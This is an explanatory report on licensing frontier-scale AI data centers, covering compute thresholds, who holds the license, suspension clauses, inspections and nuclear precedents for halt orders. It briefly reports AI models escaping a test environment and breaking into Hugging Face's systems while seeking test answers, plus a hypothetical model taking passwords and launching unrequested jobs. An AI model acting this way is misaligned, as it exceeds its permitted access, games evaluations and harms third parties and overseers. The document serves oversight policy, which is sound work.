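# Suspension Clauses and Inspection Rights in Licenses for Large AI Data Centers

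## Operating licenses, AI data centers and the law today

An operating license is permission that a facility must hold to run. Governments issue them, on stated conditions, to nuclear power plants, telephone networks and other businesses whose failures can harm people who never dealt with them. Some researchers and legislators now want comparable control over the large data centers that train and run the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. By early December 2026, neither the United States nor the United Kingdom had required a license for AI computing. The subject therefore consists mostly of bills, amendments and research designs, and older licensing systems serve as the working models.

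### What a license adds to a law or a contract

An ordinary law applies to everybody and works mostly after somebody breaks it, when a regulator or prosecutor has to find out, bring a case and prove it. A license requirement makes it an offense to run the facility without a license, whatever goes on inside, so the applicant has to satisfy the authority before operating it.

Before starting, the applicant accepts a set of license conditions, which are duties written into the license. A holder that breaches one can face a penalty or lose the license. After granting the license, the authority can withdraw it permanently or suspend it. A suspension clause is a condition that lets the authority stop all or part of the licensed activity without ending the license. For a data center, the key instruction would be a halt order, which is a binding instruction to stop specified computing. An authority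 could issue one under a suspension clause or a statute.

A contract can include terms similar to a license's, such as a cloud company's promise to a customer or a ministry to stop a job on request. But a contract binds only the parties that signed it, and the usual remedy for a breach is money. An AI company that disliked one data center operator's terms could rent from another that had not agreed to them. A license requirement applies to every facility in its class, including those whose owners would not have accepted it voluntarily.

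Some engineers use "operating license" in another sense. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), it is a cryptographic permit that a chip must have before it will carry out certain work. The issuer could set the permit to expire and then decline to renew it. If the chip needed a valid permit for all work, this would be a remote off-switch. A government might one day use such a mechanism to enforce a license, but the license discussed here is a legal permission and can exist without special hardware.

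### Inside a frontier-scale cluster

Most AI work runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that perform many calculations at once. A frontier-scale cluster is a set of linked AI chips large enough to train or serve the most capable current models. One of the biggest sites, in Abilene, Texas, is part of a building program called Stargate. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026), Crusoe, the company that built the site, has disclosed that each of the eight buildings there holds 50,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs. That makes about 400,000 chips.

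Epoch AI is a research group that tracks such sites through satellite images, permits and company statements. Its *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026) puts the electrical capacity of the site's computing equipment at 824 megawatts as of November 1, 2026. That figure is partly inferred. Oracle, which owns the chips, reported on September 10 that it had delivered six buildings and 618 megawatts, and Epoch AI assumes from the pace of construction that the last two buildings have since come into use. In *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), Epoch AI estimates that its power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. Cooling and lighting bring the planned total for Abilene to about 1,200 megawatts. The largest site on Epoch AI's current list, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has 1,246 megawatts for computing alone.

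The chips sit in racks, metal cabinets a little over two meters tall. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a standard Nvidia rack holds 72 GPUs and draws more than 100 kilowatts, roughly ten times the load of a rack in an ordinary data center. Fans cannot remove that much heat from so small a space, so liquid coolant runs through metal plates fixed to the chips and passes the heat to water. Large chillers outside the building then release the heat. These chillers are visible from space, which makes a large AI data center very hard to hide from a licensing authority.

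Cables and switches connect the chips within each rack and the racks with one another. This network lets thousands of chips work as a single machine during training, when each chip handles part of one calculation and must keep exchanging results with the others. Scheduling software assigns each job to particular chips, queues jobs that have to wait and restarts those that fail, so it is also the natural place to record who ran each job.

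The Abilene site gets its electricity from the grid and from its own gas turbines. The turbines are a main source of power, which spares the builders a long wait for a grid connection. Data centers usually also keep diesel generators for emergencies. Either the turbines or the generators could keep at least some of the chips running without the grid, so a government could not count on stopping the site by telling the utility to disconnect it.

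Several companies can share responsibility for a cluster. The operator runs the building and the machines, the tenant rents them, and the developer makes the model. At Abilene, OpenAI is both tenant and developer. The operator is harder to identify, because Oracle owns the chips but Epoch AI does not count it as the facility's operator. At Colossus 2, the owner, SpaceXAI, is itself an AI developer. Epoch AI concedes that outsiders often cannot tell who is using the computers in a finished data center. An order to stop might therefore go to a company that controls the building's doors and power but cannot tell the computing jobs apart.

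### Training, inference and FLOP

These machines do two kinds of work, training and inference. Training creates or changes a model, which learns patterns from enormous amounts of text, images or other data. Inference runs a finished model to produce outputs, such as the answer to a user's question. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026), written for Congress, describes training as often the most compute-intensive part of building a model.

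Training produces a file of numbers called the model weights. Anyone with a copy and suitable hardware can run the model. An order to halt one cluster therefore does not stop a copy from running on another.

Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations it performs on numbers with a decimal point. They measure a cluster's speed separately, in operations per second. The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to the International AI Safety Report as summarized in Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

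A regulator might have little time to intervene in a training run. Epoch AI puts the training of Grok 4, a 2025 model, at about 5 × 10^26 operations, and Abilene's top speed at about 2 × 10^21 operations per second. At that speed, the training would take about 250,000 seconds, or just under three days. No real run keeps every chip at top speed, and the speed figure assumes low-precision arithmetic, so one to three weeks is a more realistic guess. If an authority needed a month to arrange a hearing, the run it was worried about could finish first.

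### The four conditions

Four possible license conditions bear directly on stopping a cluster. The holder would have to obey lawful halt orders, admit inspectors, keep workload logs (records of which jobs ran on which chips, for whom, for how long and of what kind), and prepare and rehearse a shutdown procedure. Suppose a developer training a model in a rented cluster discovers one night that the model has obtained passwords it should not have and is starting jobs that nobody requested. The developer tells the authority, which issues a halt order covering only that developer's jobs. The operator's night staff have practiced the shutdown procedure, so they know who may give the command, what to stop first and which other tenants' work can continue. Inspectors arrive to check that the chips are idle, and they use the logs to trace the unexplained jobs and see whether any are still running in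 another building. Without the logs, they could not tell what had run on the chips before the shutdown.

### Why the idea gained attention in 2026

Before events made the idea topical, Barnett and Scher (2025) urged governments in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* to build in advance the "technical, legal, and institutional infrastructure" for halting AI development. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, and think the present course has an unacceptably high chance of ending in human extinction. They want an international halt, which is far more than a national license could deliver. They also argue that people who doubt the extinction argument should still want the ability to stop, since it would help against terrorism and geopolitical instability. This second argument is the one that suits a licensing proposal, because it supports having the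 ability to stop and leaves open whether anyone should use it.

Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, graded about three dozen measures by technical readiness. Periodic inspections of data centers got the top grade, meaning they face no technological obstacle. Software that monitors or restricts what the chips are doing got the lowest, which is for measures that lack even a working prototype. The grades are the paper's own preliminary estimates. If they are roughly right, a government could write an inspection condition today but would struggle to verify everything in a workload log. The same paper describes a 2024 plan, *A Narrow Path*, that includes licensing based on amounts of computing.

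In June 2026 the US Commerce Department placed export controls on two new models from the developer Anthropic, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic attributed the move to a report that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* reports that the controls barred only foreign nationals from using the models, but that Anthropic could not check nationality in real time and so suspended access for everyone. The department lifted the controls later that month. The federal government could thus already take a leading model out of use temporarily through a legal tool meant for exports, and the effect was much wider than the order's terms.

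The July incident drew more attention. On July 21, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had left an isolated test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking ability with some of their usual safeguards reduced, and the models were trying to get the test answers. They included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype. The intruding system carried out tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Hugging Face's security team detected and stopped the activity on its systems, and OpenAI's staff noticed it from their side. OpenAI later deactivated the prototype, encrypted it and restricted researchers' access to it.

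Experts quoted in *OpenAI's models went rogue and hacked Hugging Face* (Nolan, 2026) called the episode a wake-up call. Within days, two members of the House of Representatives introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a model shut down in certain emergencies. The incident is less straightforward evidence for licensing than that reaction suggests, because nobody refused to stop and the two companies had contained the intrusion before the public knew whose models were behind it. It does support the case for records, since Hugging Face did not know which model had attacked it when it first announced the breach, and an authority with access to workload logs might have found out sooner.

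### What the law requires of data centers now

No US federal statute requires a data center to hold an operating license because of the AI computing it does. As of July, Congress had not agreed on any federal framework for AI, according to Roll Call, so state laws and general-purpose statutes governed the technology. Britain has no such license either. China, Singapore and the European Union have their own rules on AI and data centers, which cannot be inferred from the American and British position.

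Bernard (2026), in *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge*, counted almost 400 new data center bills in statehouses and Congress over twelve months. The pressure for them comes largely from environmental damage and nuisance to neighbors, along with a broader backlash against AI. Only about 11% of the bills in the 2026 legislatures offered new or larger incentives to build, down from 32% in Bernard's earlier count. A state can become much less welcoming to data centers without examining what they compute.

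The permits and grid rules that do apply to data centers also treat a megawatt used to train a frontier model the same as one used to mine cryptocurrency. Abilene's developers had to file for an air permit and submit building plans to Texas regulators, and those filings concern emissions and construction. A grid connection agreement settles how much electricity a site may draw and who pays for the lines. On December 3, 2026, President Trump signed a law that makes eligible large computing customers pay the transmission costs assigned to them. Federal energy regulators have 90 days to propose rules on sharing those costs, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Enacts Law Making Eligible Data Centers Responsible for Assigned Grid Costs* (2026).

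Cybersecurity registration is a little closer to an operating license, since it creates a continuing relationship with a regulator. Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced in November 2025, would cover data centers that house several clients once their computing load passes 1 megawatt, and those serving a single organization from 10 megawatts. Operators that the government designates would register with Ofcom, the communications regulator, and report serious incidents within 24 hours. Ofcom could inspect them and impose fines. The law firm Gowling WLG, writing while the bill was before the House of Commons, expected it to become law later in 2026 and to take effect only after further regulations. The bill is meant to keep services secure and running, but a proposed amendment would add a last-resort power to switch them off.

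The nearest thing to a compute license is an American export rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a supplier needs a license to send advanced AI chips to an overseas data center if it knows the center will provide large amounts of computing to companies headquartered in China, other countries under a US arms embargo, or Macau. Commercial recommendation systems, such as those online shops use, are exempt. If a data center takes on such customers after the sale, its owner or operator must get a license then. Centers that already served them have 90 days to get one or "face future export restrictions."

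The same rule formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a worldwide licensing framework for advanced chips that the government had never enforced. The new threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", an official measure of chip speed, or roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips by their published specifications. Regulators add up the capacity of linked data centers, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) points out, so an operator cannot stay under the threshold by spreading the work over several buildings.

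An operating license for AI computing would need some of the same provisions as the export rule, including a measure of capacity, a way to count sites together and a duty to know one's customers. But the export rule's requirements depend on who the customer is. The rule does not restrict what a permitted customer may train, and it does not cover a data center in Texas that trains the world's largest model for an American developer.

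## Which data centers would need a license, and who would hold it

A licensing law has to define which data centers it covers. It could use the combined speed of a site's chips, as the American export rule does, or it could use electrical capacity, the number of chips, or the amount of computing in a single training run. Each measure would cover different companies and give them a different way to stay just under the threshold.

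### Four ways to draw the line

Electrical capacity is the easiest measure to check, because it shows up in utility records, building permits and satellite images, and the builder has to settle it long before chips arrive. A 100-megawatt threshold, for example, would cover every site on the scale of Abilene, but also cryptocurrency mines and ordinary cloud data centers that don't train AI models. Chips keep doing more computation per watt, so a fixed threshold would allow more unlicensed computing every year. An operator could stay under the threshold by dividing a campus among several companies with separate meters, or by declaring a hall while it is half empty and filling it later.

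Inspectors can count chips and check the count against sales records, but the count alone is a poor measure of computing power because chips differ so much. By Nvidia's specifications, one of the Blackwell chips at Abilene performs about two and a half times as many operations per second as an H100, the company's leading chip of 2023. An operator limited to 10,000 chips could therefore more than double its computing power by replacing H100s with these Blackwell chips. The law would also have to define "chip," since each Blackwell GPU has two pieces of silicon in one package and Google trains its models on processors that are not GPUs.

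Peak computing speed avoids this problem by adding up what all the chips could do if they never sat idle, whoever made them. But the threshold must specify a number format, because chips can store numbers in 16, 8 or 4 bits, and each halving of the bits roughly doubles the speed. The law must also define which machines count as one cluster, since an operator could slow the link between two halls until they legally became two clusters. An operator could also keep a cluster truly below the threshold and let each job run longer.

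The computing used by one training run is the measure closest to what worries people, since larger runs have generally produced more capable models. But it describes a job rather than a data center. Nobody knows the final figure until the job ends, and proving it afterward requires workload logs. The measure also leaves out inference. A company could avoid the limit by stopping a run just short of it, or by splitting the training into stages and arguing that each stage was a separate run.

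An operator has to know whether it needs a license before its data center opens, so the amount of computing used in training can't be the test for who must apply. Peak speed in a stated number format seems the best of the other three tests. Extra duties can then begin once a training run reaches a set size.

### One threshold in chips and megawatts

California nearly enacted a threshold based on peak speed. The legislature passed Senate Bill 1047 in 2024, but the governor vetoed it (*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, 2024). The final text defined a computing cluster as a set of machines that was connected by networking of over 100 gigabits per second, could be used to train AI, and had a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 integer or floating-point operations per second (*Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, AGORA database of AI laws, 2024).

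To turn that into chips, divide by the speed of one chip. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, rate an H100 at 989 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers, or 9.89 × 10^14:

10^20 ÷ (9.89 × 10^14) ≈ 101,000 H100s

Nvidia's standard server holds eight H100s and draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, or about 1.3 kilowatts per chip. The computing equipment would therefore need roughly 130 megawatts.

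A Blackwell chip of the type at Abilene manages about 2.5 × 10^15 operations per second in the same format:

10^20 ÷ (2.5 × 10^15) = 40,000 Blackwell chips

Epoch AI estimates that Abilene needs 824 megawatts for about 400,000 chips, or 2.06 kilowatts per chip. At that rate, 40,000 chips need about 82 megawatts, and cooling and lighting would bring the total to around 120 megawatts. Each of Abilene's eight buildings, with 50,000 chips, would cross California's threshold by itself.

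These figures assume 16-bit numbers, but SB 1047 did not specify a format. With 8-bit numbers, the threshold falls to about 20,000 Blackwell chips. A literal reading of "theoretical maximum" points to the fastest format the chip supports, which is 4-bit and lowers the threshold to 10,000 chips and 21 megawatts. An operator with 30,000 chips could have argued in good faith that it did not run a computing cluster, while the state could have argued that the operator had three times the threshold. Scher and colleagues avoid this problem by specifying the format or by multiplying speed by the number of bits, as the export rule does.

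SB 1047 set a separate threshold for models at 10^26 operations. A cluster exactly at the bill's cluster threshold would take 11.6 days to perform that many at top speed, or about a month at a more realistic 40% of top speed. With half as many chips, the same run would take two months. An owner willing to wait could therefore use a cluster well below the cluster threshold to train a model well above the model threshold.

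Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill sets far lower thresholds of 1 megawatt, or 10 megawatts for companies serving only themselves. The UK Government's *Data centres*, a policy paper updated in March 2026, explains that these figures refer to the power supplied to installed computing equipment in normal operation. One megawatt supports about 490 Blackwell chips. The thresholds are low because the Bill aims to keep services running, and a site can be very important to patients even if it is useless for training a frontier model. The paper gives the example of a heatwave in July 2022, when two data centers serving a National Health Service trust failed and most clinical computer systems at three hospitals went down. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) reports that the House of Commons considered the Lords' amendments on November 24,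 2026, and described the Bill as still going through Parliament four days later.

Two other proposals set even lower thresholds. ControlAI, a campaign group, wants to require licenses for cloud providers and data centers above 10^17 operations per second, a thousandth of California's figure. The agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would put every cluster larger than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, under international monitoring.

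| Threshold | Status | H100 chips | Blackwell chips | Power for the Blackwell chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, at 16 bits | Vetoed, 2024 | 101,000 | 40,000 | 82 MW |
| UK Bill, company's own use | Before Parliament | 7,800 | 4,900 | 10 MW |
| UK Bill, other data centers | Before Parliament | 780 | 490 | 1 MW |
| US export rule | In force | 760 | 300 | 0.6 MW |
| ControlAI's compute license | Proposal | 101 | 40 | 0.08 MW |
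| Scher and colleagues' agreement | Proposal | 16 | 6 | 0.01 MW |

The figure of 16 is based on the draft agreement's limits on training, which would ban runs above 10^24 operations and monitor those above 10^22. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, using 8-bit numbers at half their top speed, would reach the monitored level in 7.3 days but would need two years to reach the banned one. Few individuals would acquire that many chips by accident, since they cost around $500,000 in total in 2025. Scher and colleagues expect serious difficulty finding clusters of fewer than 100 chips. They rate data centers of 100,000 chips as easy to find and those of 10,000 as probably easy, and are unsure about those of 1,000.

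A very low threshold is therefore a poor fit for an ordinary operating license. At 2025 prices, ControlAI's threshold would cover anyone who had spent about $3 million on H100s, including some universities and many companies with no interest in frontier models. An authority could not monitor all of them closely. A threshold near California's would leave it with a manageable list of very large sites and less justification for failing to inspect any of them.

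### Who would hold the license

At a rented cluster, the operator can shut down the machines, the tenant decides which jobs to run, and the developer knows what the model is and where its other copies are. SB 1047 dealt with this division by giving the operator and the developer separate duties.

The operator's duties began when a customer used enough computing to train a "covered model", the bill's term for one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. The operator had to record who the customer was, how it paid and what it wanted the computing for, and to judge whether it meant to train such a model. The operator had to repeat these checks each time a customer returned. It had to keep the records for seven years and give them to the state's attorney general on request. It also had to be able to promptly shut down any resources the customer was using to train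 or run models.

The developer had to be able to stop the training and every copy of the model it controlled. It also had to consider whether an abrupt stop would disrupt critical infrastructure. This division is sensible because each company can do what is required of it. An operator cannot shut down copies of a model in another company's data center, and a developer may have no access to the circuit breakers.

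SB 1047 still had gaps. The operator depended heavily on what the customer chose to disclose, and a customer could spread its work over several providers so that none saw a job large enough to trigger the duties. The operator's duties also assumed there was a customer. At Colossus 2, where SpaceXAI trains models on its own machines, there may be nobody to identify, which would have left only the developer's duties. SB 1047 was also not a licensing law. Nobody would have needed permission to open a cluster, and the attorney general would have had to ask a court for an injunction to stop one. California's later law puts its duties on large frontier developers, as AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) shows, and leaves out the duties on cluster operators.

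*A Narrow Path*, ControlAI's 2024 plan, starts from the risk of human extinction and aims to prevent superintelligence for at least 20 years. Under the plan, the authorities could call on the computing provider, the developer or both to shut a model down in an emergency. One reader objected in an online discussion of the plan that companies would hesitate to take such a costly step, and proposed letting the regulator shut models down itself, with companies able to sue for damages if it did so unnecessarily.

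ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a brief for governments, proposes three licenses instead of one. The provider holds a compute license, which requires it to track its hardware and identify its customers. The developer needs a training license for any run above 10^25 operations and must submit a plan for reducing risks, including shutdown procedures. A company building on a licensed model needs an application license, which it gets automatically unless it makes the model significantly more capable. Unlike SB 1047, the proposal would require each company to get permission first and would allow that permission to be withdrawn. ControlAI also proposes a safety board that could order a shutdown. The group does not oppose building data centers. In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, Leahy and Alfour reject a ban on new American sites because a ban would not directly address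 the risks from AI.

The operator is the natural license holder for conditions that concern buildings and machines. The British Bill takes this approach, and so does Rwanda, whose utilities regulator, RURA, drew up license terms for Horus Labs as the company providing the data center service. The operator could then pass duties on through its contracts, for instance by making tenants accept that a lawful halt order overrides their right to the machines. But "operator" needs a careful definition at a site like Abilene, which is split between Crusoe, Oracle and OpenAI. A statute could require the companies at a site to name one license holder before it opens, and require that holder to be physically able to cut both the power and the network connection. Without such a rule, the companies might pass a halt order among themselves while the chips kept running.

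### Where the conditions could attach

A new licensing statute has the widest reach. Singapore's Digital Infrastructure Bill, passed in October, will require licenses for about two-thirds of the country's 70 data centers (Lee, 2026, *Major data centres to meet strict security, resilience rules*). The regulator can fine a company up to 1 million Singapore dollars or 10% of its turnover in Singapore, and operators may also face action if they break economic promises. The law shows that a government can license most of its large data centers, but because it concerns security, resilience and energy efficiency, it doesn't show that a government can supervise what they compute.

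Other routes rely on something the operator already wants from the government, such as permission to buy chips across a border. American export licenses for some chips just below the frontier require the recipient abroad to know its customers and control how they use the hardware, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026). The government could add halt orders or on-site reviews to these licenses without creating a new kind of license. But like the November export rule, these conditions would not apply to data centers in the United States, where most of the largest clusters are.

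The government can also set conditions when it leases federal land, though these bind only companies that want the land. On January 14, 2025, in his last week in office, President Biden signed Executive Order 14141, which told the Defense and Energy departments to find federal sites they could lease to companies for frontier AI data centers. The companies would have had to pay the full cost of building, bring new clean power, meet security standards and take part in evaluations of the national-security risks of models developed there. President Trump revoked the order on July 23, 2025, before anyone had built a data center under it. His new order kept the idea of offering federal land but was mainly about speeding up permits. If a company had already signed a lease containing the safety terms, they would have been much harder to undo, because a signed lease is a contract and remains in force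 after the order behind it is revoked.

Conditions on grid connections would cover more sites. Britain is already rewriting its connection terms, and *Demand connections reform*, a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon, describes proposals for a financial commitment specific to data centers and stricter proof that a project is ready. In some places, connection terms also let the grid operator cut power to large users in an emergency. But an energy regulator would struggle to justify a condition about AI training as a way to keep the power supply reliable, and a site with its own gas turbines could do without the connection. None of these three routes would reliably cover a privately owned site in Texas that generates its own power and trains models for an American company. Congress or the state would have to pass a statute to cover such a site.

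### Setting conditions before construction

The case for acting early is partly legal. The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires the government to pay compensation when it takes private property, and courts sometimes treat a severe regulation as a taking. Their decision depends partly on what the owner could reasonably have expected when it invested. This factor was decisive in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, a 1984 Supreme Court case about trade secrets that Monsanto had given regulators to be allowed to sell pesticides. The Court held that Monsanto had no claim over data it submitted after a 1978 law spelled out how the government could use and disclose them, but could have one over data from the preceding years, when the law had promised confidentiality. A data center owner that accepted a suspension clause before building would be in a similar position to Monsanto after 1978.

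Consent obtained this way has limits. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Court refused to treat permission to sell raisins as a special benefit that the government could trade for part of a grower's crop. It distinguished *Monsanto* partly because pesticides, unlike raisins, are dangerous. A government defending an AI license would have to persuade judges that the danger from a frontier-scale cluster makes it more like pesticides than raisins.

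Builders can include separate power switches, meters and secure log storage in the plans at little extra cost. Adding them to a finished data hall may mean draining coolant pipes, moving racks and interrupting customers who have paid for uninterrupted service.

Nuclear regulation shows how firmly the law can protect a running facility from new requirements. A "backfit" is a change that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, imposes on an existing plant or its procedures. The backfit rule, 10 CFR 50.109, generally requires the NRC to show first that the change would substantially increase protection and that the benefit justifies the cost. The NRC doesn't have to show this for changes that a plant needs to comply with its existing obligations or to provide "adequate protection" of the public. A federal court struck down an earlier version of the rule in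 1987 because it might have let the NRC weigh cost even when deciding what adequate protection required. The NRC reissued the rule without that defect in 1988.

After the 2011 Fukushima disaster, NRC staff recommended filters for the emergency vents of certain older reactors, so that operators could release pressure without releasing as much radioactive material. The benefits the staff could quantify did not cover the cost, so they also relied on other considerations to justify the filters. In 2013 the commission ordered sturdier vents and left the filters for later study, then dropped the idea in 2015.

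An AI authority under a similar backfit rule would have a harder time than the NRC, which can draw on decades of accident analysis. Nobody has a comparable way to calculate how much safety a new meter or a faster shutdown adds to a data center. Congress could write a weaker backfit rule for AI, or none, but operators would certainly ask for one, and lenders would probably insist on it.

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, August 2026) adds a reason for haste unrelated to compensation. It argues that governments could lose the ability to restrain AI as chips spread, training becomes more efficient and dangerous models come into existence. It rates some of these changes as nearly impossible to reverse and warns that no clear signal will mark the point of no return. The ratings are one researcher's judgment, but the asymmetry they describe is plausible, since an authority can relax an unnecessary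 condition more easily than it can track down chips that nobody recorded.

Acting early also risks basing the rules for buildings that will stand for decades on today's technology. A rule written in 2023 might have been based on the number of Nvidia H100 chips. A rule written in 2026 might require on-chip security features that Scher and colleagues, in late 2025, expected to need two to five more years of development. It might also focus on training just as companies get more from running finished models for longer.

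A license can state the required outcome and leave the method open. For example, a condition might require the operator to stop a named tenant's jobs within 15 minutes and prove it has done so, using switches, software or some future technology. Legislators can also set dates for reviewing numerical thresholds. SB 1047 would have required a state agency to update the thresholds for covered models every year from 2027, but not the definition of a computing cluster, so the figure of 10^20 in that definition would have stayed the same as chips improved. Britain's government plans to be able to adjust the scope of its Bill. Scher and colleagues' draft would let the head of the technical body change a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the governing council approved it.

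This answers most of the objection, but it weakens the legal advantage of having the operator's consent. The more freely an authority can rewrite a license, the less the operator knew about what it was agreeing to. A reasonable compromise would be to fix the duties when the license is granted and let the authority change only the numbers, within limits stated in advance.

### Foreign sites, small clusters and copied weights

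Even a well-drafted American license would have limited force abroad. The United States could punish an American company for moving a forbidden job to a data center abroad, but it could not send inspectors there without the host country's agreement, and it could not stop a foreign developer using foreign chips. Scher and colleagues guess that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Most AI chips are in American data centers, according to Barnett, so a domestic license would cover much of the world's computing for now, but the number of chips elsewhere is growing quickly.

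Clusters below the threshold would also escape licensing. If the threshold were as high as SB 1047's, a company could build two sites, each at 60% of the limit, and train one model across both. Researchers at leading AI companies keep publishing better methods for training over slow connections, which make the distance between sites matter less. Regulators could count linked sites together, cap the memory of unlicensed clusters or ask internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, though Barnett warns that skilled adversaries might get around that last measure. As training becomes more efficient, clusters below the threshold could also train more capable models. Published estimates put the yearly drop in the computing needed for a given level of ability at anywhere from threefold to sixtyfold. At the slowest rate, a model that needs 10^26 operations today would need about 10^25 in two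 years.

A model can run on a much smaller cluster than the one that trained it. The weights of the largest openly available models take up about a terabyte, and 16 H100s have 1.28 terabytes of memory. Such a model would fit on a cluster small enough to escape monitoring even under Scher and colleagues' agreement, which has the strictest threshold in the table. Training also leaves copies of the weights on many machines, along with saved versions from earlier stages. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem, so an operator that erased the weights on a regulator's orders could not prove that it had erased every copy.

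## How nuclear and telecom licenses let governments order a stop

American and British authorities have legal powers to stop nuclear reactors and telecom networks, and both could serve as models for a halt order on a frontier-scale cluster. Like a reactor, a cluster is an expensive machine at a fixed site that could harm people living far from it. When a cluster is rented out, its operator, like a telecom operator, may not know what customers are using it for.

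### Powers written into every reactor license

One NRC regulation sets conditions that form part of every power reactor's operating license, so the agency does not negotiate a suspension clause with each power company. The 2009 text of the NRC's *§ 50.54 Conditions of licenses* makes each license subject to all of the agency's orders, including those it issues long after granting the license, and allows the agency to suspend the license for cause. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 54.33*, these conditions carry over when the NRC renews a license, even if the new license does not include them. A company ordered to stop therefore cannot object that its license has no written provision for such an order.

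Other conditions help the NRC decide whether to stop a plant. The license holder must supply written statements under oath when the agency needs them to decide whether to modify, suspend or revoke the license. Unless the agency is checking compliance with existing requirements, it must first explain why the safety issue justifies the burden. If the NRC finds that emergency planning around a plant is inadequate and nobody corrects it within four months, the agency must decide whether to shut the reactor down. It can still let the plant run, for example because temporary measures are good enough.

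The U.S. Code's *§ 2138. Suspension of licenses during war or national emergency* also lets the NRC suspend any reactor license once Congress has declared a war or national emergency, if the NRC judges this necessary to "the common defense and security." The NRC can also take back nuclear material or order a plant to run, and the government must pay compensation for damage. A president's declaration alone does not trigger these powers.

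The new reactor licensing rules that the NRC published in March 2026 keep most of this structure. In the Code of Federal Regulations, *§ 53.117 License suspension and rights of recapture* (2026) contains the war clause, and *§ 53.1502 Specific terms and conditions of licenses* contains the duty to obey orders and the four-month deadline. Section 53.1502 also lets a plant depart from its license conditions in a national security emergency if the action is needed immediately and no action the license permits would be adequate. AI developers with military customers might well ask for a similar exception. The NRC has since proposed a broad overhaul of its reactor licensing and oversight rules, which would also apply to existing plants, according to *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026).

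### Orders that take effect before a hearing

*§ 2.202 Orders*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, sets out the procedure for stopping a plant. The NRC serves an order that states what is wrong and what the agency intends to do. "Potentially hazardous conditions" can be sufficient grounds, even if the order doesn't allege that the company broke a rule. The company normally has 20 days to answer under oath and demand a hearing. Other people whom the order may harm can also ask for one.

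The NRC can issue an immediately effective order, which the company must obey before any hearing or appeal is over. To issue such an order, the agency must find either that public health, safety or interest requires it, or that the violation was willful. It must also give its reasons in the order.

A company can challenge the urgency separately from the order itself by asking the presiding officer, who runs the hearing, to set aside the order's immediate effect. It must bring evidence that the order rests on "mere suspicion, unfounded allegations, or error." NRC staff have five days to reply, and must then persuade the officer that adequate evidence supports both the order and its urgency.

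The officer cannot pause the order while considering the challenge. Even if the company wins, the officer's decision has no effect until the commissioners who head the NRC act on it. The plant therefore stays shut throughout the dispute. This is harsh on a company that turns out to be right, but it removes most of a company's incentive to delay.

A company can also consent to an order in writing, giving up its right to a hearing and to court review of the terms it accepted. Both sides have reason to settle, because the agency avoids a legal fight and the company gets some influence over the terms, though settling is sometimes slower.

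### An order at Peach Bottom and a draft at Davis-Besse

On March 24, 1987, the NRC's regional office heard that control room operators at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania were sleeping on duty. A week later the agency ordered the plant's Unit 3 to shut down within 36 hours. Unit 2 was already off for refueling. The NRC's *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987) states that for at least five months, one or more of the control room staff had at times slept or been inattentive during various shifts, particularly at night. Managers either knew and condoned it or should have known. According to the Los Angeles Times' *A-Plant Faces Record Fine of $1.25 Million*, an NRC official testified that three of four operators and their shift superintendent had once been asleep at the same time.

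Although these findings concerned the staff rather than the equipment, the NRC saw an immediate threat to public safety, because a reactor needs somebody awake to respond when a pump or valve fails. The company had to submit a detailed plan for complying with the rules before it could ask to restart either unit. An AI authority could use the same reasoning against an operator whose night staff ignored security alarms, without having to prove that any model in the building was dangerous.

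In 2001 the NRC prepared an order to shut down another plant, Davis-Besse in Ohio, but did not issue it. The NRC was concerned about the reactor vessel head, an 80-ton steel lid on the vessel that holds the nuclear fuel. Sixty-nine tubes called nozzles pass through the lid and house the machinery that moves the control rods. Early that year, engineers at the Oconee plant had found cracks running around some of its nozzles. If such a crack grew far enough, the nozzle could fail and let the cooling water escape.

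In August the NRC asked the plants most at risk to inspect their nozzles by December 31 or explain why they could safely wait. An inspection required a shutdown, so FirstEnergy, which ran Davis-Besse, wanted to wait until its planned refueling shutdown at the end of March 2002.

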